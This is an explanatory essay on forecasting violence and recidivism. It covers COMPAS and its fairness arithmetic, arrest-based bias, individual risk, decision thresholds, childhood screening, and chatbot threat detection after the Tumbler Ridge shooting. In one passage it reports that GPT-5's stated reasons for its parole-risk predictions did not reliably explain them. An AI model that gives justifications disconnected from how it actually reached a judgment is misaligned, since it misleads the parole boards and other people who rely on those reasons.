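In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS, a commercial risk instrument for American courts, with people with no training in criminal justice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) reuses their data and describes the test. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, gave each 50 short case files from a set of 1,000, and asked them to predict whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. Police had rearrested 47% of the defendants.

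The untrained people were about as accurate as COMPAS, and so was a simple formula based on the defendant's age and number of previous offences. Most of the information available for this kind of forecast therefore seems to be in a few obvious facts. Young people with long records are the most likely to be arrested again.

Route Fifty's *AI pulls ahead in recidivism prediction* (2020) reports a Stanford and Berkeley study in which people predicted reoffending about as well as algorithms when they had only a few facts about each defendant, but much less well when they had many. The algorithms were nearly 90% accurate in some tests, though that figure means little without the base rate.

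Better algorithms can still improve on an old risk assessment tool. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, and built models that were significantly more accurate. But it also found that equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same prisoner. One model might rate someone as high risk and another as low risk, and their overall accuracy would be no reason to prefer either.

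### Language models that read the file

Large language models can read the transcript of an interview or a hearing without anyone first turning it into variables, so they might pick up some of the facts that other forecasts miss, like Lola's neighbour.

Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, used seven language models to estimate each person's risk of rearrest from the transcripts of 113 parole hearings. They compared these estimates with those of a conventional machine learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. OpenAI's GPT-5 made better predictions than the conventional model, although nobody had trained it specifically on arrest outcomes. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so language models can probably do better now.

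The result is impressive, but 113 people is a small sample. If 30 of them had been rearrested, for example, an AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about ±0.12, though a comparison of two models on the same people is usually somewhat more precise. The conventional model also used administrative variables, while GPT-5 had the transcripts, so GPT-5 may have predicted better because it had better information, used it better, or both.

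Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave for its predictions did not reliably explain them. A parole board that read a sensible justification could not assume that the prediction was based on it.

Two other studies suggest that new information matters more than the language model. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used language models to analyse messages written by residents of low-security correctional facilities. This improved predictions of reoffending by up to 30% compared with facts known before the residents arrived, though those facts were few and not very informative. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used a language model that had only the ordinary variables on a group of defendants. The model's predictions added nothing to those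 variables. None of the variables, not even criminal history, predicted reoffending well in that group, and the model's general knowledge about crime did not make up for this.

All these studies concern adults in the justice system. A language model could also analyse a seven-year-old boy's school file, and might detect something useful that a checklist leaves out. But the file would contain no information about what happens to him between then and age thirty.

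### What a model learns from arrests

Most of these models learn from arrests or returns to prison, and neither is the same as reoffending. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that a return to prison does not always mean a new crime. Arrests depend on what the police do as well as on what the person did.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 men with criminal records, and 400 men in each commit a new offence within two years. In the first district, police patrol heavily and arrest 240 of the 400. In the second, they arrest 120. A model trained on these arrests will estimate the average risk at 24% in the first district and 12% in the second, although 40% of the men reoffend in both.

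Testing the model won't reveal the mistake if the test also uses arrests. If policing stays the same, about 24% and 12% of the men will again be arrested in the next two years, and the model will look well calibrated. Data on a million more men would only make the two wrong figures more precise. Unlike the errors in the Fragile Families Challenge, this one can't be corrected with more cases or more facts about the men. Researchers need a better measure of the outcome, such as the men's own reports, though these also contain errors.

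Removing the district from the data may not help much either, because men in the first district will also have more past arrests for the same behaviour, and past arrests are among the strongest predictors in most models. If the police then use the forecasts to decide whom to watch, they will make more arrests in the first district, and those arrests will become part of the data used to train the next model.

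The distortion is probably worst for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly find by searching. Victims and witnesses report many assaults, and a killing usually leaves a body, so arrests for serious violence should depend less on where officers patrol, though they still depend on who calls the police and which cases police solve.

Language models have the same problem. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes an early experiment in which researchers showed language models 50 labelled COMPAS cases and then asked them to predict the outcomes of others. The paper warns that such datasets often contain measurement biases and errors. Laqueur and Copus gave GPT-5 no labelled examples in the parole study, but they also judged its answers by arrests.

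### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS became the centre of an argument about race when the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016). *Machine Bias* compared defendants' scores in a Florida county with their later arrests. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

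Both statements can be true of the same scores. In the invented example below, a score puts everyone's risk of rearrest at either 60% or 20%, and it is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The groups differ only in the share of members who are arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 480 (48%) | 360 (36%) |
| Given a risk of 60% | 700 | 400 |
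| Arrested again among these | 420 (60%) | 240 (60%) |
| Given a risk of 20% | 300 | 600 |
| Arrested again among these | 60 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| False-positive rate, if 60% counts as high risk | 280 / 520 = 54% | 160 / 640 = 25% |
| Share of those arrested again whom the score had rated low | 60 / 480 = 13% | 120 / 360 = 33% |

A score of 60% means the same thing in both groups. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have been rated high risk as those in group B. Of the people who are arrested again, the score misses a larger share in group B than in group A.

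This is a matter of arithmetic, and it follows from how the measures in the four-cell table are related:

False-positive rate = sensitivity × [(1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value] × [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)]

If a score has the same sensitivity and the same positive predictive value in two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rates in those groups must differ, unless it raises no false alarms at all. More accurate scores can make this difference smaller, but no instrument for predicting violence is close to eliminating it.

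A court could make the false-positive rates equal by treating the groups differently. To bring group A's rate down to 25%, it would have to count only 325 of the group's 700 people with a 60% risk as high risk. The other 375 would count as low risk, while everyone in group B with the same score would still count as high risk. Alternatively, the court could flag more low-scoring people in group B, which would equalise the rates by adding false alarms. Some people will object to both methods because they treat people with equal risks differently. Others will object to leaving the scores as they are, because a harmless person's chance of a wrong label would then depend on their group.

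The arithmetic holds whatever the reason for the difference in base rates, but the reason affects how strong the company's defence is. If members of group A really reoffend more often, the 60% is an accurate estimate of their behaviour. But if police catch a larger share of group A's reoffenders, the score is calibrated to arrests and overstates how much more likely members of group A are than members of group B to commit a crime. Arrest records alone can't show how much each explanation contributes to the difference.

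## What a risk figure says about one person and what it can justify

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute compared groups of defendants, but a judge or head teacher is concerned with one person. Suppose a psychologist tells a head teacher that a seven-year-old boy has a 30% risk of becoming violent. The psychologist also needs to say what counts as violence, by what age, and which other boys he was compared with. The full statement might be that, of 100 boys with ratings like his, about 30 had a conviction for violence by the age of thirty. Psychologists and statisticians have argued for years about what anyone can conclude about this boy from what happened to the others.

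### Can a group's rate apply to one person?

In 2007 the psychologists Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that it tells us almost nothing. They examined instruments such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories by score. Their argument has five steps:

1. The instrument's figures are rates in groups. Of 116 men in the fifth category, 41 (35%) committed further violence.
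2. Each rate has a margin of error, which widens as the group gets smaller. For these 116 men, it runs from 27% to 44%.
3. A court decides about one man, who is a group of one.
4. For a group of one, the same formula gives a margin from 3% to 91%.
5. A figure that could be anything from 3% to 91% is virtually meaningless, so courts should not base serious decisions on it.

It is a mistake to put a group of one into the formula for a margin of error. The margin shows how far the rate in a sample may be from the rate among all men with similar scores. It depends on how many men the researchers followed, which was 116, not on how many the court is judging. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, point out that the calculation for one man requires a fraction of him to reoffend. They also show that if 13,000 of 100,000 men reoffended, the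 margin would run only from 12.8% to 13.2%. Applying that rate to a single man would not widen the margin.

Hart, Michie and Cooke illustrated their method with a card game that shows what is wrong with it. A player draws one card from a full deck and wins unless it is a diamond. Their method gives a range of 12% to 99% for the chance of winning a single deal, but the chance is exactly 75%, because 39 of the 52 cards are not diamonds. Not knowing which card will come up doesn't make that 75% uncertain.

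In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) admitted that their use of the formula had problems. They blamed the developers of the instruments, saying the developers' methods had left them nothing better to use.

Karl Hanson and Philip Howard replied in 2010 that a margin of error for one person's outcome is useless for testing any forecast. A man either reoffends or does not, so unless his risk is below 5% or above 95%, the margin must include both results. They imagined a test that divided offenders into one group with a 94% chance of reoffending and another with a 6% chance. Such a test would transform the prison service, yet the margins for individuals in the two groups would be identical. The same objection applies to a psychiatrist who calls a man "high risk" without giving a number, so it would rule out clinical judgement too.

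Imrey and Dawid still accept part of the original worry. They call a figure like 35% an "individualized" risk, meaning the rate among people who share certain facts with the man, and distinguish it from the man's own risk. Nobody can measure his own risk from data in which each person has one outcome. If 30 of 100 boys become violent, each may have had a 30% chance, or 30 may have been certain to become violent and the other 70 certain not to. The data would be the same either way. A doctor can estimate one patient's own risk of migraines or epileptic seizures by watching that patient for months, because these can recur, but each boy provides only one outcome.

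This matters less for decisions than it seems to. A school that offers help to all 100 boys reaches the same 30 either way.

### One boy, three probabilities

A harder problem is that every boy belongs to many groups. If a boy in the Quebec study was rated highly aggressive and highly hyperactive by his mother and all his teachers, the study supports at least three figures for his chance of a criminal charge by age 25.

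| Description | Share with a criminal charge by 25 |
|---|---|
| A boy | 23.5% |
| A highly hyperactive child | 28.0% |
| A highly aggressive child | 43.4% |

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. All three figures come from the same children and court records, and each is correct for its group. Insurers have the same difficulty. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that a company that asks only for a client's age will calculate a different risk from one that uses the average for men.

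Combining the descriptions to look at boys who are both highly aggressive and highly hyperactive is usually an improvement, but there is no obvious place to stop. If the boy's father has a conviction, that may matter too. *Cohort Profile*, by Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), reports that in a study of boys from Cambridge and Somerville in Massachusetts, 45% of the sons of criminal fathers became criminal themselves, compared with 28% of other sons. But those boys grew up in the 1930s and 1940s, in another country. With each added detail, fewer other children match the boy, and eventually none do.

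Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, considers whether a person's risk figure might settle on a fixed value, a "deep" risk, as more details are added. He finds little evidence that it does, and notes that with enough detail even a coin toss might become fully predictable. In his account, a risk always depends on the information used. More information splits a group into higher and lower risks without making the original figure wrong for the group. In the earlier example, knowing which boys had a violent parent split a 30% risk into 60% and 10%, but the average stayed at 30%.

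Writers disagree about how troubling this is. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks do not exist. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) presents this as less of a problem, and discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. On this view, she was right to treat the figure as her own risk as long as she understood that it depended on the model used to calculate it.

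For a school or a court, the main danger is that an assessor can choose how to describe the boy after meeting him. The assessor can quote 23.5% to reassure his parents or 43.4% to argue for removing him from the school. A rule that fixes in advance which facts count would prevent this, though the resulting figure still wouldn't be the only correct one.

### Confidence in the estimate and confidence in the outcome

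A psychologist could estimate a boy's risk of becoming violent at 30% because three of ten similar boys became violent, or because 3,000 of 10,000 did. The margin of error is about 11% to 60% for the small sample and 29% to 31% for the large one, so she should be much more confident in the second estimate. But the larger sample gives her no more reason to expect this boy to become violent, and on either estimate he probably never will.

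The two kinds of confidence are easy to confuse in speech. If she tells a court that she is "highly confident in this assessment", she may mean that the 30% estimate is well supported, while the judge thinks she means that the boy is dangerous. She could avoid this by adding that 70 of 100 such boys do not become violent.

A narrow margin of error can make a figure for one person look more certain than it is, because it may leave out the effect of choices made in building the model. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models ranked patients well, with an average AUC of about 0.92. But among models trained on 10,000 cases, most of which were generated by computer from real records,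 the middle 95% of estimates for a single patient covered 39 percentage points on average. When only the sample of training cases varied, the range was 4 points.

So Hart, Michie and Cooke had a point, though their formula was wrong. Much of the uncertainty in an individual's figure comes from choices that developers make when they build a model. The usual margin of error leaves out this uncertainty, and a larger sample barely reduces it. Its size may differ for violence, which is harder to forecast than a tumour is to diagnose. Barreñada and colleagues still think such models can be worth using, because they can improve outcomes for patients as a whole even if each patient's figure is uncertain.

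### How likely must harm be before anyone acts?

A 30% risk is high for one purpose and low for another. The difference depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that acting always prevents the harm. Someone who acts is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Someone who does nothing is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

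(1 − *p*) × *F* < *p* × *M*, which is the same as *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

*A Unifying Perspective* uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. If getting wet without it is three times as bad as carrying it on a dry day, it makes sense to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%.

Suppose that offering a child's family support they don't need counts as 1 unit of harm, and missing a chance to prevent violence counts as 10. For detention, suppose that locking up a harmless person is ten times as bad as leaving a dangerous one free. The last two columns show the total harm for 100 boys who each have a 30% risk.

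| Response | False alarm | Miss | Threshold | Act on all 100 | Act on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of family support | 1 | 10 | 9% | 70 | 300 |
| Detention | 10 | 1 | 91% | 700 | 30 |

The same 30% figure justifies offering the boy support at school but not detaining him. Both conclusions hold even if the figure came from only ten boys, because the whole margin of error, from 11% to 60%, is above the threshold for support and below the threshold for detention. Doubt matters more when the estimate is close to a threshold. In the ovarian cancer study, where doctors might operate at a risk of 10%, about 11% of the models gave a different result from the majority for an average patient.

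A system that gives only the most likely outcome is no use for this kind of decision. It would label both a boy with a 30% risk and a boy with a 1% risk "not violent", although only the first is above the threshold for support. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) makes the same argument about medical AI, which often reports the most likely diagnosis when the doctor needs the patient's risk.

The formula is also based on the assumption that acting works. Suppose that support prevents violence in only one in ten of the boys who would otherwise become violent. Among the 100 boys, it would then prevent three cases, which avoids 30 units of harm, while the 70 false alarms still cause 70. The threshold rises from 9% to 50%, and the offer is no longer worth making on these figures. It might still be worth making for other reasons. For example, if the support also makes life at home calmer this year, an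 "unneeded" offer may do no net harm.

The Philadelphia probation officials made a moral and political judgement when they decided that missing a killer was ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. Statistics can't settle that ratio, and a man under strict supervision who would never have hurt anyone might have chosen a different one. People who use the formula at least have to state their ratio openly.

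*A Unifying Perspective* also shows that, if the forecasts are well calibrated, no other cut-off does better over many similar decisions. When there are only a few grave decisions, the errors may not even out, and the paper suggests that people may reasonably be more cautious. It also recommends judging the policy behind a decision instead of its result. A school that offers support to a boy who turns out fine has not necessarily made a mistake.

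### Punishing someone for a forecast

Many people object to detaining someone on a forecast, even when the forecast probability is 99%. They argue that punishment is a response to something a person has done. A boy who is forecast to become violent has not committed the predicted crime, and he can still choose not to. On this view, locking him up because most boys like him become violent punishes him for other people's crimes. A more accurate instrument would make fewer mistakes, but the detention would still be unjust, because even a boy who would have become violent is innocent when he is detained.

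Defenders of preventive detention reply that its purpose is to protect people. A health authority may quarantine a traveller with a dangerous infection, though the traveller has done nothing wrong. Future victims are innocent too, and they cannot speak in court. Legal systems already use forecasts in decisions about bail, parole and the confinement of some psychiatric patients.

This is a serious reply, but anyone who makes it must treat detention like quarantine. That means the place should not resemble a prison, officials should review the case often, and the person should leave as soon as the danger has passed. But quarantine lasts days or weeks, while a forecast about a seven-year-old covers more than twenty years, and the cohort studies show that most such children stop during that time.

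With the weights in the table, nobody needs to settle this argument for children, because the threshold is 91% and even the most aggressive group in Quebec reached only 43%. But someone who thinks only of homicide might say that a death is a thousand times as bad as a wrongful detention, which would lower the threshold to 0.1%. In the Pittsburgh sample, 37 of 1,512 boys (2.4%) killed someone, so the formula would recommend detaining all of them, including the 1,475 who did not. Anyone who thinks that would be wrong believes in a limit on what may be done to an innocent person, however much harm it would prevent.

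In a 1979 article on predicting behaviour, the legal scholar Barbara Underwood treated accuracy and legitimacy as separate issues. According to a presentation from FMHAC (2012), a Californian forensic mental health association, decisions about liberty call for the highest standard of accuracy. The objection to punishing people for what they are predicted to do would stand even if the predictions were perfectly accurate.

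None of this protects a pupil who makes a present threat, because he has already done something.

### Help that may have done harm

Accuracy can matter even when the response is help, because a counsellor may harm a family that didn't need one. The best-known test of whether such help is harmless is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which the physician Richard Clarke Cabot founded in 1935.

Cabot's team chose boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class districts, matched them in pairs on 142 characteristics, and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. The final sample had 253 pairs. For an average of five and a half years, counsellors visited the boys picked for help about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips, sent some to summer camp and advised their parents. The other boys got no special services.

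In 1956, when the participants were in their twenties, 107 of the helped men and 95 of the others had been convicted of a serious crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The psychologist Joan McCord later traced almost all of them in middle age and compared the two groups in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (McCord, 1978). In her follow-ups, the helped men had more symptoms of alcoholism and mental illness, less prestigious jobs, more stress-related illness and more early deaths than the others. Among men who had committed any crime, the helped men were more likely to have committed more than one.

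McCord later suspected that the summer camps had done harm, since boys could spend unsupervised time there learning bad habits from one another. Much of the harm appeared among boys who had been to camp. However, the counsellors chose which boys went, and Welsh and colleagues note that the counsellors may have put high-risk boys together.

The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than its fame suggests. Welsh and colleagues cite a reanalysis that found the control boys were slightly better off at the start on 19 of 20 measures. The result about repeat offenders leaves out men with no crimes, so assigning the boys by coin toss no longer guarantees a fair comparison. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) followed the men for 72 years after the programme and found no clear difference in deaths between the groups, either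 overall or before 40. The helped men's death rate at any given age was an estimated 18% higher, with a margin of error from 2% lower to 41% higher.

Five years of well-meant help apparently did not reduce crime and may have done some damage. Other programmes have succeeded. In a trial with highly aggressive boys that Pinker describes in *Early Lessons in Self-Control Bring Lifelong Benefits*, 21% of the coached boys later had a criminal record, compared with 32% of the others.

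Accuracy matters if help can harm, because a child who was never going to become violent is exposed to that harm with no chance of benefit. Suppose a programme prevents violence in 10% of the children who would otherwise become violent, but causes it in 2% of the others. Among 1,000 flagged children with a 30% risk, it prevents 30 cases and causes 14. If the flagging is less accurate and their risk is only 5%, the same programme prevents 5 cases and causes 19.

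### Labels and courts

Helping a child can also harm him by singling him out. According to labelling theory, a boy whom adults treat as a future criminal is more likely to become one. Teachers watch him more closely, other parents keep their children away, and he may come to see himself as the adults do. Cabot's team included about as many "average" boys as "difficult" ones so that belonging to the study would not identify a boy as trouble. That makes labelling a less likely explanation for any harm the programme did.

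A juvenile court applies a much stronger label, and custody adds further risks. *Mortality and Cause of Death Among Youths Previously Incarcerated* followed 3,645 young Americans who had been in custody and found that they died at 5.9 times the rate of other young people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Homicide caused more than half of the deaths. These figures can't separate the effect of custody from the effect of the lives that led to it, because courts lock up young people who are already in more danger than their peers. They are even less informative about boys who appear in court and go home. To measure the effect of a court appearance, researchers would need to compare similar boys who were sent to court or spared it by chance.

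### The French dispute over three-year-olds

In 2005 and 2006, France had a national debate over labels and forecasts. In September 2005 the national health research institute published an expert report on conduct disorder, *Trouble des conduites chez l'enfant et l'adolescent* (Inserm, 2005), commissioned by a health insurance fund for the self-employed. The report was meant to make health and justice professionals aware of early screening, prevention and treatment. Within days, a member of parliament, Jean-Marc Nesme (2005), asked the health minister what he would do about the experts' recommendation that doctors screen every child from the age of 36 months.

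Doctors, child psychiatrists and psychologists responded with a petition against both the report and a government bill on preventing delinquency. The petition was called "Pas de zéro de conduite pour les enfants de trois ans", or "No zero for conduct for three-year-olds". According to a hostile summary on the online lecture site Akadem, Nicolas Sarkozy, then interior minister, used the report to call for a behaviour booklet that would follow each child from birth to adulthood.

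The institute defended itself by saying it had described an illness. In its press release, Inserm (2005) called conduct disorder a risk factor for delinquency that doctors could act on, and warned against confusing it with delinquency, a legal concept that depends on how police and courts work. Its director, Christian Bréchot, wrote in *Le Monde* that he was shocked by accusations of political exploitation. According to Café pédagogique, an education news site, he attributed part of the anger to the rivalry between psychoanalysis and cognitive behavioural therapy, and part to fear of mental illness. The child psychiatrist Antoine Guedeney told the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin that opponents were denying real disorders in young children, though he welcomed the debate they had started.

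Each side was right about a different use of the examination. A three-year-old who bites other children every day, and whose parents are exhausted, needs help now, and giving it requires no forecast. Screening every child to reduce delinquency depends on a forecast, and forecasts from that age are weak.

The behaviour booklet would also have changed the level of risk needed to justify intervening. An offer of support that a family can refuse and forget might be justified at a risk of 9%. If a permanent record made a false alarm as harmful as a missed case, the threshold would be 50%, and very few three-year-olds would reach it.

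## AI systems that judge whether a person is dangerous

An AI system may assess millions of people, usually from only a database record or some typed words, whereas the French doctors would have met the children they screened. Such a system might be used to forecast how a child will behave as an adult, to score offenders or families the authorities already know, or to judge from someone's messages whether they are about to hurt anybody. These tasks differ in almost every factor that determines how accurate a forecast can be.

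| Task | Usual evidence | Period covered | How common the outcome is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting adult harm from childhood | Ratings by parents and teachers | 10 to 30 years | 12% of the London boys had a violent conviction by 32 |
| Scoring known offenders | Age and criminal record | Often 2 years | Police rearrested 47% of the COMPAS defendants in the 2018 test |
| Judging a present threat | Stated plans, weapons, named targets | Hours to months | Perhaps one chatbot user in several million |

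A system's accuracy on one task is poor evidence of its accuracy on another. A formula based on age and previous offences can rank defendants by risk fairly well, but it is useless for a seven-year-old, who has no previous offences. Software that recognises written threats can't assess a child who has never written one. A company that scans chats can't apply a parole instrument's accuracy figures to its own software, because nearly half of the people in the instrument's test data were arrested again, while almost none of the company's users will attack anyone.

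### What a stated plan adds

A boy's fights at seven are evidence of a tendency, but some twenty years of schools, friends and jobs will affect how it develops. A man who writes that he will attack a particular school on Friday, and who has bought ammunition, has already made several of the decisions that anyone making a long-range forecast has to guess. Few people who intend no harm do both. Police can also check whether he has a gun, and they will know within days whether he was bluffing.

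The US Secret Service and Department of Education studied 37 American school attacks in *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (2002). In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. Only 31% of the attackers were known to have been violent before, and 27% had been arrested, so a search for pupils with a violent past would have missed most of them.

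That study started with attackers and looked back, so it can't show how many pupils talk about an attack and never carry one out. *Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell and colleagues, 2004) started with threats instead. Teams in 35 schools assessed 188 threats and quickly settled 70% as jokes or outbursts of anger. Principals later reported that none of the threats had been carried out. A threat alone is usually a false alarm, so assessors also look for preparation.

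Messages to a chatbot are harder to judge than threats to a classmate, because a chatbot company often has only the text, while a classmate may know that the speaker always talks like that. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people discuss violence with ChatGPT for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account without telling the police.

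OpenAI does not dispute this. O’Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the attack. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. The RCMP police force confirmed that the company contacted investigators after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

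The dispute is over why nobody called the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and that people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that the company's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended calling the RCMP. The September complaints add that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image. One complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiffs believe it but do not know it first-hand.

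Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that politics or public relations played any part. The statements quoted in Bond and Claims Journal (2026) do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. OpenAI had said in February that it considered alerting the authorities. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by the plaintiffs' law firm, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

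British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Its attorney general also said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the victims' cases. Its lawyers argued in September that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In November the company argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, and asked to keep the chat records sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The News International's *OpenAI ordered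 to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reported on 6 December that a federal judge had ordered the records released with most redactions removed. That ruling does not decide whether the company is liable.

### Was the threshold too high?

OpenAI's rule required an attack to be both "credible" (likely to happen) and "imminent" (likely to happen soon). The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it exactly might have hesitated to call it imminent. A rule that requires both conditions can exclude someone who is likely to attack, but not soon.

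OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that an account can now meet the criteria even if the user never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered that account today.

The original decision may still have been reasonable given the information reviewers had. Everyone now knows how this case ended, just as reporters know what became of the boy who threw a chair at nine. Judging a rule that would have reported her to police requires looking at the other accounts OpenAI banned for violent content in the same months. If there were 1,000 similar accounts, including hers, and none of the other users hurt anyone, the rule would also have reported 999 harmless people.

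That might still be the better rule. According to Edelson, OpenAI told the *Globe and Mail* that referring users too often could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced. The distress is real but small compared with eight deaths, and a low probability of violence can justify a response that does little harm. The stronger objection is that 1,000 weak leads could delay the police response to a good one.

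A call might not have prevented the attack, although the province asserts that it would have. Officers would have needed to find grounds to act, and their action would have had to remain effective for eight months. The chat records should help show how alarming the messages were, but they can't show how many other users wrote similar things.

### Ten attackers among 100 million users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, ten of whom will attack someone in the coming year. A detector correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, a far lower false-positive rate than any childhood screen achieves. It would still wrongly flag about 10,000 people, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged users would be a future attacker.

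The usual reply is that people check the detector's flags before any case goes to the police. At OpenAI, trained staff read each flagged conversation in context, and a smaller number of cases get a deeper investigation using structured criteria. In the invented example below, reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms, and further checks remove 90% of the rest.

| Stage | Future attackers | Other people | Share who are future attackers |
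|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 10 | 99,999,990 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Passed on by reviewers | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Still a concern after further checks | 7 | 10 | 41% |

The reply is a good one, because a list of 17 people that includes seven future attackers would be very useful to the police, and no forecast from childhood comes close to it. But the table's figures hold only if each stage brings new evidence. If reviewers read only the messages that triggered the flag, a convincing short story that the system flagged by mistake may fool them too. To remove most of the remaining false alarms, someone has to learn whether the user owns a weapon, has named a real person or has frightened their family, and only police or relatives can find out much of this.

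Each stage also removes some attackers from the list. In the example, three of the ten are gone by the end, and strangers have read the private conversations of about 10,000 harmless people.

The number of false alarms also depends on the period the rate covers. The calculation treats 0.01% as the share of harmless users flagged in a year. If the detector flagged 0.01% of them every day, it would produce about 3.65 million false alarms a year, and reviewers would have to read 10,000 conversations a day. A company that advertises a false-positive rate should therefore say whether it applies to messages, conversations or people, and over what period.

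### Referral rules and published counts

OpenAI said on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many referrals concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from. The company also gave no figure for any earlier quarter. In a four-cell table, 200 would be the total for the "flagged" row, but we can't divide that total into people who would have hurt someone and people who would not.

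OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans, and linked to two news reports. Rijo reports that one was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He must therefore have been arrested in June, before the quarter that the figure covers. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

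If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life, though nobody can observe what the man would otherwise have done.

Other OpenAI figures measure different things. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data that governments made to the company in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous six months. The same page lists 126,597 reports that OpenAI made to the American clearing house for child exploitation in six months, so the company can publish exact counts.

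OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. To help readers judge OpenAI's forecasts, the report would need to give the number of accounts at each stage of review, the number referred, and what police found. It should also count the attackers whom the company had never flagged, or had flagged but not referred. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to any list of measures.

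OpenAI has also added responses short of calling the police. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations when someone seems fixated on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if the company deactivates their teenager's account over violence. A mistaken alert to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken police visit, so the company can justify alerting parents on weaker evidence.

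Other firms' published rules are more general. Google's policy on government requests allows it to disclose information if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and lists school shootings as an example. Anthropic's privacy policy also permits disclosure to protect people's safety. Neither policy commits the firm to disclose, or states how likely or imminent the harm must be.

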